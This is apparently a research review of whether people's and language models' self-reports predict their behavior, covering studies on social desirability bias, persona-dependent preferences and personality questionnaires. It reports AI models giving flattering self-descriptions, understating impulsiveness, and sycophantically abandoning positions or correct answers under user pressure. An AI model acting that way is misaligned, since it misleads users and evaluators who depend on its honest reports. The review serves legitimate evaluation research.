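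Epley and Dunning trace part of the problem to people neglecting base rates, the share of a population that does something. In the daffodil study, 83% of students said they would buy a daffodil and 43%, the base rate, did. Even if all the buyers had said yes beforehand, a student who said yes had only about a 52% chance of buying (43/83). A sensible forecast would therefore start from how many students usually buy and move up only somewhat for good intentions. In two further studies, they found that people were unwilling to consult base rates when predicting their own behavior, but used them more readily when predicting other people's.

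Dunning argues that people think of others as constrained by circumstances and of themselves as acting on their intentions. For example, students give too much weight to their target score when predicting their own exam results, but predict other students' results from past scores. The size of the error may depend on culture. At a summer school on Mallorca, children from more individualist countries such as Britain donated far fewer candies than they had forecast, while children from more collectivist countries such as Spain donated about as many as they had forecast. Both groups forecast their peers' donations accurately. Other differences between the children could explain the result, but it shows that people can make unbiased forecasts of their own generosity.

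These findings mostly concern how high the forecasts were overall. Dunning uses correlations from one of the voting studies to compare how well students and their peers predicted which students would vote. Students' forecasts of whether they would vote correlated with their actual voting at 0.51. Forecasts by peers who had received five pieces of information about a student's view of the election correlated at 0.48. But that information came from the students themselves and included how interested they were in the election, so the peers' accuracy depended partly on self-reports.

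Dunning advises asking what other people would do in the same situation, or letting someone who knows a little about us make the forecast. In most of these studies, people predicted how their peers in general would behave, so they had no particular person to flatter. Friends and relatives can also forecast well, at least outside the moral domain. In one study Dunning cites, roommates and parents were better than the student at predicting how long the student's romance would last. Language models can also make flattering forecasts about themselves, as Llama did when it predicted that it would never give up a correct answer.

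### Personal values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes values as life goals that guide people across situations, and his theory sorts them into ten types. Some types can conflict, such as stimulation (wanting novelty) and tradition (wanting to preserve customs). Because the theory covers these conflicts, it suits the study of priorities better than research on traits such as talkativeness does.

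Observers' ratings of a person's values match the person's own ratings nearly as well as their ratings of personality do. Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, found a median correlation of 0.47 between self-reports and observer reports for four broad groups of values, compared with 0.51 for the Big Five. After correction for measurement error, both medians were above 0.65. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that observer reports of values were no less stable than self-reports over three years.

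Dobewall, Schwartz and colleagues conclude that people judge the values of those they know well with remarkable accuracy. But friends may partly be repeating what people say they care about, which could be a poor guide to how those people act when following their values requires sacrifice.

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, examined how values relate to common, recurring behavior and found large differences between the ten types:

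- Stimulation and tradition related strongly to the behaviors that express them.
- Hedonism, power, universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and self-direction (independence) related moderately.
- Security, conformity, achievement and benevolence (concern for the people close to us) related only marginally.

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms hide part of the connection between values and behavior. If everyone in a group expects its members to help their friends, even people who care little about helping will usually do it, so their behavior will differ less than their values do. Even an accurate report of someone's priorities would then predict little about how they act.

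If this explanation is right, people may judge their own kindness accurately despite the weak result for benevolence. To test whether someone's stated concern for others is real, researchers should then look at situations where norms are weaker or where following them takes some sacrifice.

### Altruism in economic games

In economic games, being generous costs players money. In the Dictator Game, one player receives money and decides how much, if any, to give to a stranger, who has no say. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* (Binder, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) compared people's choices in such games with their answers to a questionnaire about giving help, punishing people who exploit a group, and moral courage. Across 22 studies, 5,806 people answered the questionnaire, and 1,843 of them also played games.

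The researchers measured moral courage with a newer game. Participants watched a powerful player keep a large sum, take money from others without giving a reason, and exclude some of them from the payout. Participants could then risk their own payout by sending that player a message that everyone would see.

Self-reported help giving had a correlation of 0.27 with the amount people gave in the Dictator Game, and self-reported moral courage had a correlation of 0.24 with sending the message. Self-reported punishment of others had no significant relation to whether people paid to punish someone who contributed too little to a group project, or to how much they paid. Binder and colleagues note that descriptions of punishing others tend to sound hostile, which may make people reluctant to endorse them.

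A correlation of 0.27 can correspond to a noticeable difference in behavior. Binder and colleagues' statistical model implies that, in the studies that told participants the other players were fictitious, a person with average questionnaire scores had about a 77% chance of giving something, while someone who scored one standard deviation higher on help giving had about a 94% chance. But the self-reports and the other predictors in the model explained only about 9% of the variation in whether people gave.

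Scores for help giving and moral courage each predicted behavior in the matching game and not in the others, so the answers reflected more than a general claim to be a good person. But the three questionnaire scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.33 to 0.63) than with behavior, so the questionnaire probably partly measured a general style of self-description.

These results are typical of research on games. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 770 studies of 51 traits and six games, and found average correlations between traits and behavior in the games ranging from −0.18 to 0.26. The correlation depends on the trait. In *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, a study of 340 people, giving in the Dictator Game correlated at 0.30 with self-reported honesty-humility and at 0.17 with agreeableness.

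Some of the weakness comes from the games, because people often choose differently when they play again later. Binder and colleagues cite earlier studies with retest correlations of 0.57 to 0.63 after six weeks and 0.36 after 124 days. If we treat these as reliabilities, the noise ceiling is between 0.75 and 0.79 for the shorter interval and 0.60 for the longer one. The same ceiling would apply to a friend's rating as to a self-report. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet cite higher retest correlations, of about 0.70 to 0.80, which would put the ceiling between 0.84 and 0.89.

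The correlation of 0.27 for giving is therefore between about 30% and 45% of the ceiling, depending on which estimate is right. The lower retest figures may also reflect real changes in generosity over four months, which a questionnaire taken on the day of the games could in principle detect. Noise in the games lowers the correlation for self-reports but doesn't explain most of the shortfall. Binder and colleagues did not compare self-reports with observer reports, so their study can't show whether friends' reports would have correlated more strongly with giving.

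Games are also limited as predictors. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet report that behavior in one game correlates with behavior in another at only about 0.40. A single game is a narrow sample of someone's conduct, and Binder and colleagues recommend combining several trials. They also discuss a study by Kosfeld and colleagues in which the best single predictor of giving was a questionnaire item that described almost the same game and asked people what they would do. Such a specific question may predict well because it leaves little room for interpretation, but people may also give what they said they would in order to be consistent.

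Choices in games are also uncertain evidence of someone's values. In three of the six studies with games, participants' choices did not affect their pay, and in the others the stakes were at most $1.25 or €1.25. Money can also matter more to some players than to others. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite research by Carlson and Crockett (2024) in which 47% of online workers gave financial need as their main reason for keeping a bonus instead of donating it. Someone who keeps the money to pay overdue medical bills may still be right to call themselves generous.

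## What carries over from people to language models

Psychologists explain people's mistakes about themselves by pointing out that people remember much of what they have done, have private thoughts, and like others to think well of them. The asymmetry model of who knows what about a person depends on these facts, so what it predicts for language models depends on whether they resemble people in these ways.

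### Memory

Someone who rates their own generosity can recall times when they gave or refused. A deployed chat model usually has no record of its other conversations, so if it describes its habits correctly, the information must come from its training or from the text in its current context.

A person's history also makes their answers fit together. *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* (Carpi and De Vincenzo, 2026) compared 111 Italian students' answers to a ten-item personality questionnaire with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The model answered 150 times as an unspecified Italian student and 150 times as students with a stated age, field of study and living situation. The correlations between traits resembled the human pattern modestly in the first case (0.37) and hardly at all in the second (0.08). Carpi and De Vincenzo suggest that the model builds each answer from learned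 associations and cues in the prompt, "without an enduring individual history" to constrain the whole set. This is weak evidence about self-reports, since an old model was playing students on a very short test, but it illustrates how answers can be plausible individually without together describing a believable person.

### Privacy

Researchers who have a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can inspect its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text), whereas friends can't see what happens in a person's brain. Even without the weights, researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked how fair some fictional workers' wages were, and collected 4,440 ratings from people and 518,400 from each model. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) note that a model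 can take every test with no memory of earlier ones, and that researchers can change one detail and observe its effect.

Inspecting a model's activations can work better than asking the model. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, had three small open models write messages from users with given traits, such as "friendly" or "vicious", and then asked each model whether the author seemed warm or cold. The answers matched the original trait 62% to 81% of the time. Probes, simple classifiers trained to find a pattern in activations, were right 80% to 90% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they learned from labeled examples and the models answered without any.

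Observers can therefore see more of a model than of a person, but they can't see everything. Most outsiders don't have the weights of commercial models. Ten thousand replies to harmless requests also reveal little about how a model behaves under pressure, and testers may not think of the situation that matters or be able to stage it convincingly. A model's trait is low in observability if it shows mainly in situations nobody has tested.

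### Approved answers without a motive

People often give answers that make them look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. The usual explanation is that they want approval. Training a chat model to give replies that people approve of could produce the same bias, even if the model has no wish to impress anyone.

An early demonstration came from Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave models from four developers a 100-item Big Five questionnaire, varied the number of questions in each prompt, and started a new session for each batch. GPT-4's average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, moved toward the desirable end of every trait:

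| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Recognizing the test seems to matter. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five random questions more than 90% of the time, and telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect as asking five questions together. Wording every item in reverse reduced the shift by about half, so a habit of agreeing with everything explains only part of it.

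Salecha and colleagues did not measure behavior, so we can't tell which set of answers was more accurate. GPT-4's one-question scores were all fairly close to the midpoint of 3, and those answers may have been noncommittal rather than honest.

O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, found a similar pattern when four models from 2024 answered as a random member of the public. In 14 of 16 comparisons, they reported better health or healthier habits when the questions appeared together rather than separately. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. O'Malley notes that a full questionnaire may also push answers toward a clinical style, and that isolated questions may produce middling answers. The second explanation can't account for every result, because the two GPT-4o models' isolated answers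 about alcohol were near the bottom of the scale. GPT-4o mini even reported more drinking on the full questionnaire.

Another way to look for social desirability bias is to compare models with real respondents. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), three models simulated people answering a 2020 American election survey. On average, the models favored socially desirable answers more than the respondents did, and the respondents may also have adjusted their own answers to look better.

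The format of a questionnaire affects how much models can slant their answers to look good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families made-up characters with known personalities. They told the models to answer as those characters, either honestly or to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to impress shifted all 45 scores (five traits for each of nine models) significantly toward the desirable end. When the models had to choose between two equally desirable statements, only four of the 45 scores shifted significantly. The paired format recovered the characters' personalities somewhat less accurately, though it also collected half as many answers. The study shows how much models can slant rating-scale answers when told to,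 but it doesn't measure how much they do so unprompted.

If the bias in models comes from training, remedies that work by removing a person's motive for it may fail. One such remedy is to describe a fictional person with many attributes and ask people, for instance, how likely they would be to hire that person, rather than asking directly what they think of a group. This can hide the purpose of the study and so reduce the bias. Weeber and colleagues found that it did not have this effect on eleven open models. Models trained to follow instructions tended to favor marginalized groups, and some rated people from Syria above people from Poland or Ukraine, the reverse of the bias in the human answers. Yet negative biases persisted in tasks that measured them less explicitly. Weeber and colleagues suspect that naming a group triggers behavior learned in post-training. The models were judging other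 people, so the results bear on self-reports only by analogy.

Indirect questions sometimes work. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes research in which less desirable values, such as hedonism, appeared in models' answers to indirect prompts but not in their answers to direct questions. An indirect question may help only if it leaves out the words that training has tied to an approved answer.

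A model's answer also depends on whom it is about. Deas and McKeown repeated their test with messages presented as the user's own, and the user asked for the model's impression of "me". The models leaned strongly toward "warm" and "competent", and their accuracy on warmth dropped to between 48% and 52%, about the same as guessing. Versions without instruction training were also inaccurate but didn't necessarily lean positive, which again points to post-training as the source of the positive lean. This bias favored the user rather than the model itself. But the same model was more accurate when the question was impersonal, which is a good reason to compare questions about "you" with questions about AI agents in general.

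### Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing

Even an unbiased answer is hard to interpret if the question works differently for models. A test has measurement invariance across two groups if respondents with the same level of a trait are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists often check this with a simple model of each item:

answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

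The loading is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. If the loading differs between groups, the same score can mean different things in each group.

Sühr and colleagues examine the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. With standardized scores, the square of the loading is the share of variation in the answers that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. GPT-4's answers were about as closely related to neuroticism as to open-mindedness.

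But the human figure describes differences between people, while GPT-4's describes differences between runs of one model. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population can be disputed. They had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. A constant trait can't explain variation between runs, so a loading can be low even if the trait is very stable.

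An earlier study, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), first treated each model as a single respondent. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 often agreed with both a statement and its opposite, for example that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. GPT-4 did this more than 89% of people do, which is suggestive but not statistically significant, and the other two models were well outside the normal human range. When the models answered as 100 different characters, their answers did not sort into the five traits. Standard reliability scores were still high for GPT-4 and Llama 2, so a questionnaire can score well on reliability without measuring what it is meant to measure.

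*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of repeated runs by comparing 50 models on 45 human questionnaires. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in their scores, and tests of empathy, mindfulness and emotional control were all closely related to it. Models at one end agreed more readily with statements about inner experience, and models at the other end with statements that human raters considered socially desirable. This description of the dimension is incomplete, since the raters' judgments of what the statements were about explained only 22% of the differences in how the statements related to it. Still, a model's low empathy score may partly reflect how rarely it claims to have feelings, and may reveal little about how it treats an upset user.

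When a model's questionnaire answers don't predict its behavior, the model may have described itself wrongly, or the questionnaire may have measured something else. The second explanation is much less likely if the model wrongly forecasts a specific act, such as how often it will abandon a correct answer.

### Whose values a report describes

An actor who plays a villain still has preferences of their own. It is less clear what would count as a language model's own preferences. In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, users talk to the Assistant, which is one of many characters the network can produce.

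Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and recorded which task they chose. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, with higher numbers for tasks the model preferred more. They then repeated the test with prompts that assigned other personas. The utilities of an "evil" persona correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, so the Assistant's preferences were a poor guide to what the evil persona would choose.

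The personas did share some internal mechanisms. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe to predict the Assistant's utilities from its activations. When they applied the probe to the evil persona's activations, its predictions correlated at 0.24 with that persona's own utilities. In Gemma, they could also change the model's choice between two tasks by adding the probe's pattern to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. Depending on the direction and strength of this change, the model chose a given task between about 1% and 99% of the time.

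They found no clear sign of preferences that the model keeps whatever persona it adopts. Their search was limited because most of the personas came from prompts. When they compared Qwen's default Assistant with a sadistic persona trained into its weights, a probe for one could not predict the preferences of the other.

The Assistant's self-report may thus be accurate about the Assistant but wrong about what the same network does once a user has talked it into another role. Observers who have only seen the Assistant will make the same mistake. A fair comparison between self-reports and external ratings has to use the same persona for the reports, the ratings and the behavior. In the experiments by O'Malley and by Okada and colleagues, models answered as someone else, so the results show more about how models respond to questionnaires than about what the Assistant believes about itself.

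### Three predictions

Self-reports should do best on neutral matters that outsiders cannot see, because training has less reason to favor one answer and outsiders have no large sample of behavior to judge from. This assumes that the model has some usable information about itself, which is doubtful given its lack of memory. Contreras offers a first hint that neutrality matters. Self-reports tracked human ratings best for verbosity and failed to track them for caution, perhaps because post-training favors caution more strongly. But both traits are visible, so the result doesn't test whether self-reports have an advantage on hidden ones.

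Models' self-reports should also understate their harmful behavior, though their forecasts could be too low and still be in the right order. If training models to describe themselves in a certain way causes this error, it should be larger for questions about "you" than for generic questions.

Finally, ratings pooled from several observers should be more accurate than one observer's, for the same reason as with people. The gain should be smaller when the observers are language models with similar training, because they are likely to share many errors.

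## Personality questionnaires compared with model behavior

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that models' answers to personality questionnaires predict their behavior. If they did, questionnaires would be a quick way to decide where to test more closely, since a model can complete one in seconds, while a thorough behavioral test may take thousands of prompts.

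### Trait scores and behavior

Han and colleagues gave 12 models trained to follow instructions a Big Five personality questionnaire and a questionnaire about self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The models ranged from a Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also questioned six of the smaller models as they were before this training. The trained versions described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and social desirability bias shifts answers in the same direction. The trained versions' Big Five answers also varied about 40% less between runs.

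The researchers then measured behavior in four tasks adapted from psychology.

| Task | What the model does | What counts as the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing that some lose points | Number of cards |
| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma, then answers again after the user states the opposite view | How often it switches to the user's answer |
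| Honesty | Answers a factual question and rates its confidence, then rates it again on seeing its own answer | Whether confidence matches accuracy, and whether it stays the same |
| Implicit bias | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups | How closely the sorting follows stereotypes |

These tasks measure only part of what they are named for. Honesty here means that a model's confidence is accurate and steady, not that it tells the truth when a lie would be convenient. The dilemmas have no agreed answer, so a model that changes its answer may be treating the user's view as a reason to reconsider. In Blandfort and Pawar's exam test, by contrast, the models gave up correct answers.

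Each model completed the questionnaires and tasks under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and repetition. For most pairs of trait and task, there was an expected direction based on research on people. For example, agreeable people tend to conform more. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. Only Qwen3-235B matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, for 82% of its links. GPT-4o (68%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64%) also matched more than half, but those results could be due to chance.

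Chance alone would make about 5% of the links between self-reports and behavior significant. A link that runs opposite to the human pattern could still help predict behavior if it were dependable, but at least some of the links were not. Higher self-reported agreeableness went with less sycophancy among the six small models and with more among the six large ones.

Han and colleagues also tried to change the models' personalities. They instructed the models to be agreeable, then checked whether they could tell from the models' scores that the instruction was present. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by about 52 (a logistic regression coefficient of 3.95). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by only about 1.03 (a coefficient of 0.03), which is indistinguishable from no effect. The sycophancy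 result varied across three ways of writing the persona, but even the largest coefficient, 0.32, corresponds to odds only about 1.4 times as high. A persona meant to increase self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire answers without reliably changing how many cards the models turned over.

### Broad traits and specific acts

When a personality questionnaire fails to predict a model's behavior, the limits of the questionnaire may be part of the reason. Kocielnik and colleagues cite psychological research in which correlations between a broad trait and a specific behavior rarely exceed about 0.20 in people. A test that looks for the human pattern in a single card game is therefore looking for an effect that is weak even in humans.

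Broad traits do better at predicting broad outcomes. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) notes that people's Big Five self-reports predict mortality, divorce and occupational success, each of which depends on many acts over many years. Suppose that a trait correlates at 0.20 with each of 20 different acts, and that the acts correlate at 0.15 with each other. The trait's correlation with the average of all 20 is then:

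0.20 × √(20 / (1 + 19 × 0.15)) ≈ 0.46

Averaging over several acts, like averaging ratings from several observers, cancels much of what is peculiar to each one. The sycophancy task averaged over many dilemmas, but all of them were yes-or-no dilemmas, so whatever is peculiar to that kind remained in the score.

The alternative is to ask a narrower question. According to the specificity principle, a self-report predicts behavior best when both are equally specific about the action, its target, its context and its time. For example, someone's general kindness is a weak guide to whether they will give blood at work on Friday, so it is better to ask whether they intend to.

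The psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behavior builds on this principle. In the theory, three things shape a person's intention to act: their attitude to the act, the pressure they feel from others (the subjective norm), and how much control they think they have over the act. The intention then leads to the behavior. In a meta-analysis that Kocielnik and colleagues cite, people's intentions correlated with their behavior at about 0.47 on average, more than double the usual figure for broad traits.

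### The same questions in one session or two

Kocielnik and colleagues, including most of the team behind *The Personality Illusion*, used this theory to test whether the earlier result came from the models or from the questionnaire. They studied 11 models from eight developers on the same four tasks. Each task had two policies, usually opposites, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains in the card game. On a seven-point scale, the model rated how sensible a policy was, how much others expected it, how easily the model could follow it and whether the model intended to. The prompts did not tell the model to act consistently with its ratings.

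The model then did the task, either in the same session or in a new one with the same settings. For each model, the researchers scored how closely its behavior followed the policy and correlated that score with its ratings. They then combined the results across models. The last column below comes from another experiment, in which the models played different characters.

| Task | Self-report used | Same session | Separate sessions | Separate sessions, with personas |
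|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk-taking | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

In the same session, answers to specific questions correlated with behavior far more strongly than answers to broad ones. Across the first three tasks, the average correlation was 0.40 for specific questions, compared with 0.06 or 0.07 for the best Big Five trait on each task. Of 88 Big Five correlations within models, only three were significant, fewer than chance would produce, and only one of those was in the expected direction. Han and colleagues' finding of more significant correlations than chance would produce did not replicate.

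The Big Five's failure is partly due to unreliable scores. When Kocielnik and colleagues gave a model the questionnaire again in a new session with the same settings, its scores on the five traits correlated with the earlier ones at between 0.01 and 0.10. The small differences between settings were almost entirely noise, so they could not have predicted anything in a new session. *ActTraitBench* (2026) also cites research in which leading models' questionnaire scores often changed on retesting.

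Personas made one trait, openness, much more stable, with a correlation of 0.61 between sessions. When openness and behavior were measured in the same session, openness correlated with risk-taking at 0.21, about as strongly as broad traits do in people, but its correlations with honesty and implicit bias were close to zero. Stable scores therefore did not make the Big Five a generally useful predictor of behavior.

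### What the correlations compare

The average of 0.40 for models measures something different from the human figure that Kocielnik and colleagues say it matches. The human figure shows whether people with stronger intentions act accordingly more often than other people do. The model figure compares different policies and settings within each model, so it does not show which models are more sycophantic than others. The system prompts were minimal. One was blank, one called the model a helpful assistant, and one told it to respond to instructions.

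The study has little evidence on that question. Models that reported more neuroticism turned over fewer cards, as expected. But models that reported more openness showed more stereotyping, the opposite of what research on people predicts. The other six Big Five comparisons between models were inconclusive. The researchers suggest that self-reports could help in choosing between models, but mixed results from 11 models are weak support for that suggestion.

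The number of observations also makes the correlations look more certain than they are. Each model contributed about 54 observations per task, 27 for each policy. For honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias, these formed two clusters, one per policy. Suppose a model rates calibrated confidence at about 6 and stable confidence at about 4, and its behavior follows the first policy more closely. The correlation will be high even if the ratings within each cluster have no relation to behavior. In effect, the 54 observations show only whether the model gives the higher rating to the policy it follows more closely.

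The card game was the exception, because intention and play also varied together within each policy. As a check, the researchers compared the difference in a model's ratings of the two policies with the difference in its behavior in each setting. The correlation for risk-taking rose to 0.46, while that for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.02. This check does not work for honesty, because keeping confidence stable is not the opposite of keeping it calibrated, so the study's strongest positive result is also one of the hardest to interpret.

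The clusters suggest a simple explanation for the negative correlation for implicit bias: models endorsed unbiased sorting more than quick, intuitive sorting, but followed stereotypes whichever policy the questions had described. The correlation therefore may not mean that models become more biased as they state stronger intentions to be fair. In the check across matched settings, only a weak relation remained (0.16). Kocielnik and colleagues compare the negative correlation to findings that people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it, though they do not claim that the stated intention causes the stereotyping. Under either reading, a model's stated intention to be unbiased does not assure developers that it will sort without bias.

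### Why the link for sycophancy disappeared

Changes in the models' behavior explain this better than changes in how they described themselves. Their self-reports on sycophancy were fairly consistent between sessions (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophantic behavior in the shared session had almost no correlation with that in the separate one (−0.02). The equivalent behavioral correlations were 0.98 for implicit bias, 0.45 for honesty and 0.41 for risk-taking.

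The questionnaire itself had influenced the behavior. After answering questions about independent judgment, models almost never switched to the user's view. After questions about deferring when uncertain, they switched in 43% of dilemmas. In a new session without a questionnaire, they switched in 55%. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 went from rarely switching to switching most of the time.

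In the shared session, the model's context still included statements endorsing independent judgment, so its answers helped produce the behavior they seemed to predict. The new session lacked that text, and the behavior no longer followed the ratings. A developer who tested for sycophancy straight after such a questionnaire could wrongly conclude that a model resists pressure, even if it gives in most of the time in ordinary use.

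Even questions unrelated to the task changed the models' behavior. After the Big Five questionnaire, models switched to the user's view in only 17% of dilemmas, and they turned over an average of 13.2 cards instead of 8.9. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that answering any questions about oneself brings traits and values into the context, which influences later replies. They advise collecting self-reports and measuring behavior in separate sessions.

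They also propose a way to predict which links between self-reports and behavior will persist when the two are measured in separate sessions. For each task, they compared how far the choice of policy shifted the self-reports with how far it shifted the behavior. In sycophancy and risk-taking, behavior shifted more, and little or no link remained in separate sessions. In honesty and implicit bias, the self-reports shifted more, and the link largely persisted, though for implicit bias it was negative. This pattern makes sense if behavior that shifts easily depends mostly on the current context. But four tasks are very few, and two random orderings of four items match perfectly about once in 24 tries.

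### Which models kept the link, and why personas did not restore it

Only two models kept a clearly positive average correlation across all four tasks in separate sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5's correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. The other nine models' correlations were near zero or negative.

Honesty accounts for much of this. In separate sessions, the honesty correlation was 0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.97 for Llama 3.3 70B, while most of the other models were at 0.15 or below. These two models' ratings matched how they reported confidence even when the questionnaire was absent, and their results on the other tasks did not offset that match. Qwen3-235B had an honesty correlation of 0.95, but its average over all the tasks still fell from 0.72 to −0.14, and its sycophancy reversed between sessions.

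The reason for these models' strong honesty links is unknown. The developer alone cannot explain them, since Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged −0.53 in the same session and 0.10 in separate ones. Chance may also have contributed, because each model's result is based on only a few independent comparisons once we account for the clusters.

The blank and one-line system prompts may have given the models too little identity to stay consistent between sessions. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this with 30 short character descriptions, including a former Olympic discus thrower, a TV set designer and a youth pastor. The personas made the self-reports more consistent, raising the correlation between intentions in the two sessions from 0.53 to 0.67. But none of the nine models gained a clearly positive link with behavior, and the link weakened in the two that had one, to 0.40 for Claude Haiku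 4.5 and 0.50 for Llama 3.3 70B. For sycophancy, the average link rose only from −0.07 to 0.09.

The personas made the models' self-descriptions more consistent but did not tie their behavior to those descriptions. This is less surprising given that the researchers chose the characters for variety, and a set designer, for example, has no particular reason to defer to a user about a moral dilemma. The agreeable persona in Han and colleagues' study was more relevant to sycophancy, so its failure is stronger evidence that a persona can change how a model describes itself without changing what it does.

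Most of the prompts also told the model to answer as a study participant and not to mention being an AI. The results may therefore describe how models play a human participant better than they describe the Assistant that users normally meet.

### Statements matched to scenarios

Taubenfeld and colleagues made the self-reports specific in another way, by deriving the behavioral test from the questionnaire. They collected 260 statements from established questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They discarded statements that made no sense for a chatbot, such as one about sweating when anxious, and rewrote the remaining 155 to be about giving advice. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes became one about recommending that others do so.

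A language model then turned each statement into scenarios in which a user must choose between two actions, one that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. In one scenario, the user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. Three people checked every scenario, and 2,262 remained. To test whether the checkers were paying attention, the researchers secretly paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%. A weak result is therefore unlikely to come from scenarios unrelated to the statements.

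Each of the 25 models rated its agreement with the statements and, separately, gave advice 20 times in each scenario. The main comparison used only scenarios on which people were divided. When nearly everyone favors acting fast, even a model that generally recommends caution may have good reason to agree, so its advice would not show that it was wrong to describe itself as cautious.

The self-reports still predicted the advice poorly. The models underrated their impulsiveness, and their ratings often failed to show which models would give more empathetic, assertive or impulsive advice than others. Within a single model, stronger agreement with one statement than another did not consistently mean that the model favored the matching action more often, and for several traits the relationship was negative. Taubenfeld and colleagues interpret the negative trends as a sign that there is no dependable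 relationship, not as evidence of a stable reverse one.

Noise in the behavior is an unlikely explanation. On average, more than 90% of a model's 20 answers to the same scenario recommended the same action, and the researchers averaged over many scenarios. Their response format is a more serious concern. Because most models otherwise hedged, the researchers required them to recommend exactly one action in no more than two sentences. This kept the models from hedging or suggesting taking more time, as a cautious adviser might well do. The rule could explain some of the mismatch on impulsiveness, but it explains less of the failure to rank the models, since it applied to all of them.

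The scenarios also test what models recommend to people. A model that tells a user to book a trip might still check the budget before spending money on its own initiative.

Contreras addressed another possible explanation for the gap between self-reports and behavior, which is that human questionnaires ask about the wrong things. The study built a 100-item questionnaire around traits on which models' behavior differs, instead of traits taken from human psychology. The gap remained for every trait except verbosity. Matching the questions to the behavior seems necessary for good prediction, but these two studies suggest that it is not enough.

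### The missing outside forecast

Han, Kocielnik, Taubenfeld and their colleagues tested whether self-reports predict behavior, but none of them asked an outsider to predict the same behavior. A low correlation in these studies therefore does not show that external ratings would be more accurate, because some behavior may be hard for anyone to predict.

Although Kocielnik and colleagues did not set out to do so, their data allow a rough comparison of how well a model's self-reports and its behavior in the shared session predict its behavior in the separate one. Behavior in the shared session was a far better predictor than stated intentions for implicit bias (a correlation of 0.98 against −0.66) and a better one for risk-taking (0.41 against 0.12). For honesty, it was a slightly worse predictor than the model's stated attitude (0.45 against 0.53).

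For sycophancy, both would have been useless, at −0.02 and −0.07. The evaluator would have seen the model resist pressure while its endorsement of independent judgment was still in the context, and would have had no reason to expect it to give in later. Behavior in a session without a questionnaire might have been a better guide, but the study only compared behavior in sessions with a questionnaire to behavior in sessions without one.

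## Stated value priorities compared with model choices

If a model gives both honesty and kindness the top score on a questionnaire, the scores don't show which it would prioritize when the two conflict. Many researchers therefore ask models to choose between two options. A model's stated preferences are the ones it reports, while its revealed preferences are the ones implied by its choices in concrete cases. Economists have long found that people's stated and revealed preferences can differ.

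### From paired choices to a ranking

Suppose a model picks honesty over loyalty in 15 of 20 differently worded questions. Elo ratings, which chess players use, turn such counts into scores. If *d* is honesty's rating minus loyalty's, then:

probability of choosing honesty = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

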